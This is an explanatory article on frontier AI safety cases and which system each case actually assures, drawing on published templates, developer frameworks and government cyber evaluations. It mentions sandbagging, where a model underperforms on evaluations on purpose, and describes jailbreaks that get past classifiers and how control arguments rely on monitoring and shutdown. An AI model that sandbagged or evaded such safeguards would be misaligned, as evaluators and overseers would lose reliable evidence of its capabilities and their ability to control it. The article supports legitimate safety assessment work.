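# What published frontier AI safety cases treat as the system they assure

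## What a safety case is about and where it says so

A safety case sets out step by step, with evidence, why people can consider a system safe enough for a particular use. The UK nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and aviation, the railways and makers of driverless cars have since done the same. In the last few years, researchers, governments and companies have tried to apply them to frontier AI, the general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable ones of their day. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that safety cases appear in the policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and in international reports on AI risk. According to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers or regulators can use a safety case as the basis for important decisions, such as whether to deploy a system.

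The boundary of a reactor or an aircraft is usually clear. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases rely on well-specified boundaries and stable architectures. An AI system has neither, since its behaviour varies with its prompts and its risks shift when someone fine-tunes it (trains it further) or connects it to new software.

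The top claim of a safety case is that something is safe, and that something is the case's assured object. Published proposals for frontier AI differ considerably in their assured objects. Suppose a developer trains a model and offers it to the public in a chat product, where a separate program called a classifier screens conversations for misuse. The developer also provides an interface (an API) that lets programmers build the model into their own software, and one software firm uses it to build a coding agent with access to the firm's servers. The developer's own staff use the model without the classifier. If the developer then publishes an argument that "the system" poses no unacceptable risk, "the system" could mean the model, the chat product, the coding agent, or the model and all its uses together.

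### The four components

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides the standard definition of a safety case into argument, evidence, objectives and scope. The argument explains why the evidence is enough, and test results without that explanation are not a safety case. Evidence consists of observable facts that support the claims, such as evaluation results, expert judgements and records of procedures. An objective is an outcome the developer has to establish, so having run the best available tests does not qualify. In the paper's example, the developer must show that the probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below $10^{-7}$ per year. Scope is the range of conditions under which the argument holds.

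The scope of a safety case defines the system it assures. Buhl and colleagues want the scope to specify the system's architecture, training and safeguards, along with its deployment context, such as whether outsiders can download the model's weights (its learned numbers) or can only reach it through an API. They also want it to list which later changes the case tolerates, which require a new case, and any other restrictions, such as an expiry date or an excluded use like medical diagnosis. They admit that scope is hard to define for frontier models, because many people use them for open-ended purposes and nobody can assess every scenario. A developer might have to fall back on separate cases for specific applications, though it would have commercial reasons not to.

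A safety case in this sense is about an individual system, unlike a safety framework, which is a developer's company-wide policy for managing risks from all its frontier models.

A safety case also covers a period of time, and safety engineers complain that AI researchers have made that period too short. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early and influential framework, deliberately concentrates on deployment decisions, including deployment inside the company. Feakins and colleagues respond with a comparison to aerospace, where engineers can call an aircraft safe because of choices they made throughout its development, and the fact that test planes do not crash is only one step in the argument. The complaint applies less to Buhl and colleagues, who describe a safety case as a living document that the developer starts during design and keeps updating after release,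 although they too use deployment as their main example. A case that covers training is partly about how the developer conducted itself, as well as about the finished product.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

The safety consultancy Adelard developed the Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) notation for laying out the reasoning in a safety case. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that a reader can assess as true or false. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the notation to a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, and a simplified version of its reasoning is enough to show the parts.

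One example is the claim that a model cannot help a beginner break into critical infrastructure. An argument splits this into two sub-claims, that the model cannot help find weaknesses in the software and that it cannot help exploit them. The split works only if finding and exploiting cover everything that matters, so the diagram includes that assumption as a side-claim. A further argument replaces the sub-claim about finding weaknesses with the testable claim that the model scores below a set level on a collection of hacking puzzles. This replacement also needs a side-claim, that the puzzles and test conditions resemble a real attack. The scores are the evidence. A defeater is a reason why a claim might fail despite its evidence, for example that evaluators under commercial pressure picked puzzles the model does badly on.

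Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the other common format, serves a similar purpose using goals, strategies and solutions, and has separate boxes for context and assumptions.

Much of the published work stops short of a full case. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues for the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes a sketch, which is a best guess at the argument for one particular system, from a template, which is a rough argument that others can fill in for their own systems. Its list of unsolved problems begins with how to specify the top-level claim. The institute's *Safety cases at AISI* explains that someone writing a sketch has to guess at details such as the deployment environment or the limits on the red team (testers who play the attacker). Those guesses make holes in the argument easier to find, but they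 also make the argument harder to reuse.

### Four kinds of argument, and what each takes in

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer might make into four kinds, and expect developers to move down the list as AI grows more powerful:

- Inability: the AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with nothing holding it back.
- Control: the AI could not cause a catastrophe given the measures around it, such as monitoring.
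- Trustworthiness: the AI could cause great harm but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the AI to be safe.

The choice of argument largely determines which system a safety case covers. A safeguard is a measure for preventing harm from a capable model, such as refusal training, classifiers, access limits, monitoring or account bans. An inability argument sets all safeguards aside, while a control argument depends on them, so the system it calls safe has to include them. Refusal training is harder to remove than a classifier, because it is part of the model's own weights, while a classifier is a separate program that the developer can switch off. Testers may therefore have to make a version of the model without safeguards first, for instance by fine-tuning the refusals away.

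*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) says that a scaffold mediates between a language model and its environment and structures the model's reasoning and planning. The coding agent in the example is a model plus a scaffold. The paper argues against inferring an agent's behaviour from the bare model's answers, because the two can differ in their inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. There is some evidence that the difference matters for safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites an evaluation on 750 embodied tasks, which require an AI to act in a physical or simulated space. In that evaluation, the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of underlying model did.

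Scaffolds also enter safety cases through elicitation, in which testers try to bring out the most a model can do by using better prompts, tools such as a web browser, scaffolds and fine-tuning. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team will probably not find the best scaffold for a given task. The red team therefore has to argue either that its scaffolds come close enough to what bad actors would build, or that the developer can watch for advances in scaffolding and reassess.

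### Five places to look for the boundary

Readers can find what a safety case covers in its top claim, the description of context, the assumptions, the claims marked as out of scope, and the set-up in which testers gathered the evidence. The illustrative sketch in Buhl and colleagues, for an imaginary model with a trillion parameters, is a good example to try this on.

The safety case's top claim is that "the AI system" poses no unacceptable risk in the deployment context, which does very little to define the system. The description of that context gives more detail. Anyone with a free account can reach the model through an API, and an AI assistant monitors activity and flags suspected violations to a member of staff. On that description, the system assured is a model together with a monitor and at least one employee.

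Even safety engineers disagree about what a context description does in a safety case. Under the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), context limits the scope of a claim, and the supporting argument must not contradict it. But Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, showed that a box labelled "control system definition" can be read in at least three ways: as a claim that the system in operation matches the definition, as a way of identifying which system the argument is about, or as a pointer to a document with more details. Only the first can turn out false. So if the imaginary developer quietly drops its monitor, a reader who takes the box as a claim will conclude that the safety case no longer holds, while one who takes it as identification will conclude that the case still holds, but only for the old system, which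 is no longer running.

Assumptions can narrow or widen the system that a safety case covers. In GSN, an assumption is a statement that the author intentionally leaves unsubstantiated, and Adelard suggests using one to mark where another party deals with part of the scope. For example, a developer could assume that customers with fine-tuning access will keep to the terms of service. The assumptions in Buhl and colleagues' sketch widen the system to cover the model after outsiders have improved it. They include a margin for a year of expected improvement in scaffolding and prompting, and for additional training with over 10% of the computing power used in the original training run.

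An out-of-scope marking can exclude a use, a hazard or a whole level of the argument. The template by Goemans and colleagues, for example, deals only with cyber risk and marks the claim of overall safety as out of scope. Buhl and colleagues say in a footnote that a developer that excludes a use may still have to explain how it will prevent people from using the system that way.

The sketch makes an inability argument, which claims that the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. Capability evaluations support this claim, and they don't depend on the monitor. The sketch therefore treats two different things as the system. Its context description implies that switching off the monitor changes the system and may require a new case, even though the change would not materially affect the argument.

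Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness, but real safety cases can have the same mismatch. The top claim must fit the decision management has to make, while the evidence comes from whatever testers had at the time, perhaps an earlier version of the model in their own scaffold with the classifier off. In CAE, the step between them is called substitution, which Goemans and colleagues describe as replacing a claim about one object with a claim about a similar one. A side-claim has to account for the difference between the two objects. If the author leaves it out, the test score and the top claim can both be correct without the claim following from the score.

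### Three claims about one model

The developer in the example could write any of these at the top of its safety case. They cover the same harm and period and differ only in the object being assured.

- Over the next year, *the model without its safeguards* poses no unacceptable risk of enabling a serious cyberattack.
- Over the next year, *the chat product with its classifier* poses no unacceptable risk of enabling a serious cyberattack.
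- Over the next year, *the software firm's coding agent* poses no unacceptable risk of enabling a serious cyberattack.

To assure the model without its safeguards, the developer needs the evidence that Clymer and colleagues list for inability. A red team works out how users or the AI itself could do the damage if nothing restricted them, and designs proxy tasks that the AI would have to manage to carry out those plans. The model must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning on them. The developer must also show that fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant abilities, that the model will stay incapable for the whole year, and that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers. The result also applies to the chat product and to use by staff, and it applies to the coding agent if the testers' scaffolds and tools were as good as the firm's. It is also the claim that will stop holding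 soonest. Buhl and colleagues expected in 2024 that models would eventually cross the dangerous thresholds if capabilities kept accelerating, and that developers would then need other arguments.

For the chat product, the developer can concede that the model is dangerous, but it needs evidence of how often determined red-teamers get past the classifier, what the classifier misses, and how quickly the company bans an account. After release, it should check whether the real success rate matches the estimate in the safety case, as Buhl and colleagues recommend for refusal techniques. Test scores for the unprotected model mainly show how much the classifier has to stop. None of this evidence applies to the developer's staff, who use the model without the classifier.

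Someone has to test the coding agent as the firm assembled it, with the firm's prompts, tools and actual server permissions, and find out whether any classifier screens its traffic. The firm knows most of this, but the developer knows how it trained the model and what the model can do under heavy elicitation, so neither can easily complete the case alone. The system may also change after the tests. The firm could finish testing in March and be running an agent with a different model by June. Lee and colleagues note that applications often depend on models that third parties maintain and may update outside the system owner's control, which undermines the assumption that the configuration can be frozen after certification.

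## Claims about the model without its safeguards

The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues is an inability argument, so it assures a model without its safeguards. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, produced it in November 2024 with what is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The template's glossary defines "AI System" only as the hypothetical system that the template assesses, so readers have to infer the system's boundary from the claims.

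### From "no unacceptable risk" to a test score

The example of the hacking puzzles comes from the middle of a longer argument, which starts from a broad claim and narrows it until a test can settle it. The main line goes as follows, with the authors' own labels (C for a claim; further on, E for evidence and D for a defeater):

- **Objective:** the system poses no unacceptable risk of any kind.
- **C1.1:** deploying it poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
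- **C2.1 and C2.2:** without safeguards, it gives no real help to people making conventional attacks, and it poses no risk of novel ones.
- **C3.1:** it cannot raise a technical non-expert to a higher level of skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
- **C4.1 and C4.2:** it scores below a threshold on the puzzles for each of these two skills.
- **C6.1 onwards:** it stays below the threshold in each test set-up, such as an automated test or an experiment with human participants.
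- **C7.1 and C7.x:** a particular test produced a low enough score, and the testers brought out as much of the model's ability as the case requires.

The template covers only the cyber branch. A full safety case would also have to divide risk into domains, such as cyber, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and show that the list is complete and that individually acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. Goemans and colleagues set no number for acceptable risk, although Buhl and colleagues had put a probability in their sketch a month earlier. Goemans and colleagues thought that nobody could yet evaluate such thresholds reliably, and that comparing test scores with one would suggest more rigour than the field had.

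A risk model in the template combines an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. The template has seven grades of attacker, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced nation state. The technical non-expert in the worked example might be a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. "Uplift" means that the AI model brings this person up to the standard of a higher grade. The nearest is a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience.

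This definition misses some ways a model could be dangerous. If an apprentice uses a model to attack a hundred targets instead of one, that isn't uplift under the definition, because the attacker is still an apprentice. The definition also excludes attacks a model carries out on its own, because there is no human attacker to uplift. Goemans and colleagues list both as subjects for further research, and in 2024 they considered autonomous attacks speculative.

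The developer only has to test the easiest risk models, since an AI model that fails at those is unlikely to manage anything harder. This limits the testing but assumes that AI models and people find the same things hard. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, warns that AI struggles with some tasks that humans do quickly, but easily completes others that humans find hard. An AI model could therefore fail at an "easy" risk model and still be dangerous in a "hard" one.

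A model's scores on the puzzles mean little without human scores for comparison. Ideally, the developer would have non-experts and apprentices attempt the same puzzles using only internet search, and set the threshold from the results. But volunteers in a study may not try as hard as a criminal would, and a total score can hide how separate skills combine in a real attack.

All these steps have to hold at once. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, took a fragment of the template with seven components and asked how sure a developer must be of each to be 95% sure of the conclusion. If the components are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, the confidences multiply:

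$$0.993^7 \approx 0.95$$

The developer therefore has to be about 99.3% sure of every component. At 95% for each, confidence in the conclusion would drop to about 70%. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to find 99.3% very hard to reach, particularly where a component is a judgement about the future. These components are also only a small part of the whole argument. Confidence might be higher if several different lines of argument supported the same claim.

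### Scaffolds as part of the test

The template introduces scaffolds at the testing stage. A technically skilled attacker might achieve more by building an agent around the model than by chatting with it. Goemans and colleagues therefore want automated tests of agents as well as experiments with people. The template still assures the model, and uses scaffolds to find out what the model can do.

How thoroughly testers must elicit the model's abilities depends on the attacker in the risk model. For the most demanding cases, they need the best elicitation methods known, refined over several rounds until obvious failures disappear and further effort yields little. The template permits less thorough elicitation for less sophisticated attackers. This seems too lenient, because a data analyst who could never build a good agent can download one. The glossary defines the standard as what the attacker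 could foreseeably do to elicit the model's abilities, and a developer would have to read that broadly enough to include using other people's software.

Evaluators can watch public leaderboards to see what scaffolds achieve with similar models. They will miss improvements that people keep private, and they cannot match the private data on software flaws that a nation state might use for fine-tuning. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the threshold conservatively to leave a margin for both. A model could also underperform on purpose (sandbagging), but Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024 and expected fine-tuning to give some assurance against it.

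Some published test scores cannot support an inability claim, even if they were carefully produced. AISI estimates trends by giving models a simple scaffold and only 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per task, which it says understates what they can do. The token limit makes models of different dates comparable, and without it recent models succeed so often that the calculation breaks down. A developer who cited a low score from this set-up would have no support for C7.x, the claim that testers had elicited enough of the model's capability.

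### Novel attacks and the developer's conduct

Conventional attacks use well-understood techniques already in use, so a developer can list the important ones and test for them. Developers can't write tests for novel attacks that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on three other kinds of evidence for these: that the developer monitors downstream use and the wider threat landscape (E2.1), has a protocol for revising the safety case when something new turns up (E2.2), and can take the system offline quickly (E2.3).

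This evidence supports a claim about the developer, that it would notice a novel attack and act in time, rather than a claim about the model. A developer could have all three in place for a model that is excellent at inventing attacks, or none of them for a model that can barely write code. Goemans and colleagues define a safeguard as a technical or social mechanism for preventing, mitigating or managing the risks of deployment, which clearly includes monitoring plus an emergency shutdown. By their own definitions, then, the claim about novel attacks depends on safeguards, and only the claim about conventional attacks is an inability claim.

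The two categories also leave a small gap. The paper calls them opposites, so together they should cover every possible attack, but the glossary defines novel attacks as ones that use currently unknown methods. A technique that researchers have described but no attacker has yet used is neither unknown nor currently observed, so it belongs in neither category.

The dependence on conduct explains why the deployment context matters so much to the argument, even though how people get hold of a model shouldn't make much difference if it really cannot do the harm. The template leaves this context to be specified in a real case, including whether the release is staged or global and whether outsiders get API access or the weights. Goemans and colleagues single out open models as harder because nobody can effectively take a copied model offline, and say that a safety case for one may need more foresight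 and more future-proof risk modelling.

The paper names two defeaters for this part of the argument and leaves the answers to a fuller safety case. A novel attack could cause harm before the developer can notice and respond, and monitoring may not catch downstream use of open models in time (D2.1). Developers also have strong incentives not to shut down a model or withdraw it from the market (D2.2).

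Neither defeater affects the claim about conventional attacks. For open-weight models, D2.1 undoes the claim about novel attacks, at least as the template supports it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer who releases weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, control access or withdraw the model. Those abilities make up most of E2.1 and E2.3. For a model behind an API, D2.1 depends on how quickly the developer can act, which it could measure in a drill. D2.2 is harder to settle in advance, because the shutdown protocol is a document that matters only when following it would be very expensive. The claim about novel attacks can hold for a hosted model only if readers have good reason to trust the developer.

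### The case for ignoring deployments

The inability claim is still very attractive, especially for a general-purpose model, whose uses nobody can list. If the model cannot do the harm, the developer doesn't have to enumerate its deployments, and a jailbreak, a theft of the weights or a careless customer cannot make it do the harm. The developer also doesn't need to keep a classifier up to date, and a reviewer doesn't need to trust that it will. All these advantages depend on good elicitation.

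AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* points out that people implicitly make an inability argument whenever they use capability evaluations to show that a system is safe. It considers the template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities. Confidence should fall as scores approach the threshold, because it then matters more whether the tests measure the real danger, whether the threshold is in the right place and whether the model is sandbagging.

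Developers will still need parts of the argument after that. In AISI's example, a developer that relies on safeguards against misuse must also argue that the system is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally. A full safety case would need arguments about the organisation as well, for example that it has a good safety culture and properly trained staff.

### Noticing when the claim has expired

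A model's weights can stay the same while people get better at using them, so an inability claim can stop holding even if the developer changes nothing. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer must prepare a new safety case once outside improvements have used up the margins it allowed for them.

Cârlan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, turned this idea into a partly automated system for managing revisions and demonstrated it on the cyber template. They borrowed safety performance indicators from the driverless car industry. An indicator ties a claim to something measurable, so the developer can use a bad reading to identify which part of the argument to revisit.

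A sensible indicator for the claim that the testers elicited enough of the model's capability would be the best score anyone has published with the same model. In an invented example, the threshold is 40% and the model solved 20% of the puzzles in the testers' scaffold. If a hobbyist's agent then reaches 32%, the model is still under the threshold, but the claim about elicitation was false and the developer has some warning.

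The warning has to leave enough time to act. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded that trend too. Most of this progress comes from new models, which would need their own safety cases anyway. But AISI also found that a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack that no model had completed before, so a safety case should state which version it covers. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, an indicator can still show that the claim has failed, but the developer can do little about it.

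### The December 2026 result

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, who also gives the figures for each model:

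| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | – | – |

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists important limits of the test, drawn from the technical report. The network had automated protection but no human or AI team responding to the intrusion. It was small, had no cloud services or real users, and ran without some recent patches and one standard Windows defence. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

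AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards too, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) warns that the results therefore do not reflect performance in public deployment. This warning is important for a claim about OpenAI's products, but it doesn't apply to an inability claim, which is about the model without safeguards.

The result does not refute the template's worked example, because Zero Energy is not critical infrastructure and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. But a model that can take over a hardened network when given only a goal would very likely be useful to a data analyst who typed in that goal. The template gives the data analyst $1,000 and several weeks. For each model, the median run took less than two days and cost less than $500.

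The test's limits don't support the claim either. A developer making an inability argument has to show that the models would fail against a well-defended company, and the test did not establish that. Zorz also reports AISI's view that better scaffolds, bigger budgets or human guidance could each improve the results, which suggests that the models can do more than they did in the test.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, provides better evidence of a limit. Irregular concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real-world systems, but that the model was not capable of successfully attacking fully hardened targets. A developer could perhaps make a narrow inability claim about such targets, but it would not satisfy the template, which requires the model to fail at the easiest harmful tasks.

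OpenAI has in effect given up the inability claim for these models. Before Astra's release, it said it could not rule out the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its risk policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Constantin reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating at launch and that AISI thinks its results support the rating for both models.

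Since the Critical level includes novel attacks, the rating also counts against C2.2. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues noted that no language model release had led to a novel attack. In Zero Energy the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, and Constantin says AISI had not seen this in its earlier networks. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a developer relying on monitoring and an emergency shutdown would have had about that long to notice and act.

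OpenAI's case for releasing Astra depends on the model's safeguards. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber restrictions, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't measure what either model can do with the safeguards off.

### Weaker models and other risks

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, the hardest available test. This is poor evidence of inability, because a claim of inability requires failure on the easiest test. In Irregular's tests, the model averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. OpenAI rated it "High", the level below Critical.

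The leading open-weight models are weaker still, though probably not by enough. In mid-2026 AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI's short tasks use much the same grades as the template (non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert). At every grade, GLM-5.2 was comparable to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

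GLM-5.2 did worse on a longer simulated attack with 32 steps, stalling on average around step 11. This result would only weakly support a developer's claim of inability, because AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going, and a better scaffold or a human assistant might supply the latter. AISI also made no special effort at elicitation and says it probably underestimated the open models slightly.

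AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a rough idea of how weak a model must be for an inability claim to be convincing. Models completed 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and 50% by the time of the report in 2025. That year, AISI also tested the first model that could complete tasks meant for experts with over ten years of experience. The template sets its threshold at apprentice level. Leading models of late 2023 were probably far enough below that for a convincing inability claim, but those of 2025 were already in the range where confidence in such a claim should fall, so the template now best suits small or old models.

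There is less published evidence on other risks, and it suggests that inability claims would not be easy to support for leading models. The law firm CMS, summarising the same report, says that models outperform PhD-level baselines in biology and are catching up in chemistry. Those results come from question-and-answer tests on general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques. AISI also saw considerable progress in generating protocols and solving problems in the lab. A developer might still argue that a model cannot give a novice the practical skill to make a biological weapon, but could no longer cite a low score on a knowledge test as evidence. The developer would have to run experiments with people doing comparable, harmless laboratory work and show that the model made little difference.

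## Claims about the model together with its safeguards

A developer that has given up the inability claim, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, can still write a safety case for the model as served to users, with its refusals, classifiers and account checks running. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the developer likewise argues from its mitigations once a model has dangerous capabilities.

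*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) develops a control argument, one of the four kinds of safety argument in a 2024 framework that Joshua Clymer also led. The example concerns an imaginary developer that offers an AI assistant through an API. The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the risk of some type of large-scale harm above a threshold T, which is an expected amount of harm, such as a number of deaths per year.

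The developer concedes that a version trained to answer every request would give attackers meaningful help. It aims to reduce the risk to that of a weaker model with no safeguards. The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests and uses classifiers to check each request and answer. New users must prove their identity, and those who keep making suspicious requests lose their accounts. In serious cases, a staff member reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. The developer also pays people to report jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) and updates the assistant and classifiers every 24 hours to block known ones.

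So the system this case calls safe includes staff, a budget and a daily maintenance routine as well as software.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

The developer first measures how much work it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of requests representative of what an attacker would need help with. Red team members then try to get useful answers from the protected assistant, and the developer records how long they take. An answer scores 1 if it is as helpful as the unprotected model's answer, 0 if it is useless, and something in between if it helps partially. Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests they fulfilled in a given time.

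Account bans need a separate test, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for vulnerabilities and produce more erratic results. In the main test, the developer tells testers when they would have been banned, but lets them continue and adds a time penalty to their score. A second red team tests the identity checks to estimate how large the penalty should be. Experts then adjust the penalty to account for methods that a criminal could use but a tester legally cannot.

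The second stage converts time into harm. Clymer and colleagues call this an uplift model, and its central formula gives the expected harm per year:

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

Here $a$ is the number of attempts per year and $D$ is the damage a successful attempt does. $p(t)$ is the chance of success for someone who spends time $t$ on an attempt, and $f_T(t)$ describes how long people are willing to spend on an attempt. The developer calculates $R$ for a world without the assistant and for one with the protected assistant. The difference is the uplift, which has to stay below T.

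The red team's results come in through $p(t)$. If an attacker makes $Q$ requests per day and needs $E(r)$ extra days to get past the safeguards for $r$ requests, then

$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

where "pre" and "post" mean before and after the developer adds safeguards. In this model, safeguards never make success impossible. They make it take longer, and the benefit comes from the people who give up.

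As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 20 attempts a year, and attackers who get 100 requests answered have a 10% chance of success, while those who get fewer have none. Without safeguards, an attacker making five requests a day needs 20 days, and 40% of attackers last that long. That gives $20 \times 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.8$ successful attacks a year. If safeguards add 60 days and 5% of attackers last the full 80, the figure falls to 0.1. If the same work takes 120 days without AI and 2% last that long, the baseline is 0.04. Over that baseline, the assistant adds 0.06 successful attacks a year with safeguards and 0.76 without them.

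(The paper's printed formula for the baseline uses the curve for the unprotected assistant. This must be a slip, since on that formula a protected assistant could never add any risk.)

In the example, the safeguards work only because few attackers persist for 80 days. If 20% did, the protected assistant would add 0.36 attacks a year instead of 0.06, even with the same classifiers and red-team results. The developer estimates persistence by surveying experts. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is still generally more useful than no model.

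### Assumptions about users, access and response

The attackers in this safety case are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they need at least two weeks to have any chance of success. The uplift model assumes that their attempts are independent and that they make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all the assumptions conservative.

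The case has to address more capable attackers differently, so one of its main claims is that the assistant could push the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one particular route to harm. For all other attackers and routes, this is an inability claim, supported by evidence from capability tests. A safety case for the protected assistant therefore still depends partly on what the model cannot do even with its safeguards removed.

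Members of the red team must be more skilled than the average novice and have at least the same resources. The developer pays them well for success, and they should own no shares in the company. Their skill affects how many jailbreaks they find. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from Anthropic's August 2026 account of its risks that AISI was much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other methods were. Results from those other methods alone would have made the safeguards look stronger than they were.

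The case assumes that attackers use the API through accounts and face all the safeguards. It offers two pieces of evidence that the safeguards will stay in place: the developer has committed to keeping them, and nobody outside the company seems both motivated and able to remove them. This evidence doesn't address mistakes by the developer.

The developer also promises to respond to new dangers. It estimates the risk before release, keeps the red team working afterwards, and corrects the deployment within a month if the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold. If better safeguards can't fix the problem, it restricts access. The one-month limit is arbitrary, and Clymer and colleagues test it by simulating a jailbreak that suddenly makes every safeguard useless. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because the novices still need time to do the work.

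This margin depends on attackers being slow. Clymer and colleagues say their approach is hard to justify when someone could do great damage with a few requests, and they leave fast-moving threats an open problem. Cyberattacks may well be such a threat, given how quickly OpenAI's models took over AISI's test network.

### Google's safety cases for deployments

Google DeepMind made safety cases part of its company policy in February 2025, when version 2.0 of its framework called for them where misuse was possible. Version 3.0, from September 2025, extended them to large-scale internal deployments, where Google's own staff use the model. The latest version, 3.1, is Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April.

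The policy uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if Google did nothing to reduce it. There are CCLs for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Once a model reaches one, Google requires a safety case, which it defines as "an assessable argument showing how severe risks associated with a model's CCLs" have fallen to an acceptable level. For misuse, Google says the argument may draw on:

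- how effective the mitigations are;
- the scope of the deployment;
- the capabilities and mitigations of other publicly available models;
- how often related events have happened and how severe they were.

The definition mentions only a model, a word Google uses to cover all versions whose basic capabilities come mainly from the same original training run. But Google's governance body approves deployments, and before an external release it must find that "the increase in likelihood of harm from the proposed external deployment" is acceptably low. The same weights could therefore be approved for a small group of trusted testers but not for the public.

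Google requires these mitigations for misuse only when it gives people outside the company access to the model. For employees, it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient at present. The rules for AI research and misalignment also cover "high-risk" internal deployments, such as using a model to build security infrastructure or automate machine-learning research. Google therefore now judges internal use by what staff do with the model rather than by the scale of the deployment.

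The third item in the list concerns other companies' products. If a rival already offers an equally capable model with worse protection, Google can argue that its own release adds little risk. This is a reasonable way to decide whether a release makes the world more dangerous, but a poor way to judge whether the model with its safeguards is safe, because the answer could change when the rival withdraws its model, even if Google changes nothing.

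Version 3.1 also introduced a lower set of thresholds, Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but less than severe harm. A model that reaches one of these but no higher threshold gets an assessment of the remaining risk, without a safety case. Google considers scaffolds earlier in the process, when it tests what a model can do and tries to anticipate the systems people will build with it.

Google says its assessors "could" consider how likely it is that someone will circumvent, deactivate or subvert the mitigations, and what would happen then. The wording makes this optional, but a safety case for a model deployed with safeguards would be incomplete without it.

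### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI covers similar ground in two documents rather than a single safety case. Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Capabilities Report covers what a model can do, and a Safeguards Report describes the protective measures and assesses how well they work (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). Both reports inform the decision to release the model.

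The first report covers the model without its safeguards, as an inability argument does, and the second covers the safeguards. Neither report alone makes a claim about the product, so someone has to combine them and judge whether the safeguards are good enough for that model. OpenAI made this judgement for the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna. It treated all three as "High" in cyber and in biological and chemical capability, and said that safeguards adapted to each model's abilities sufficiently minimised the risks.

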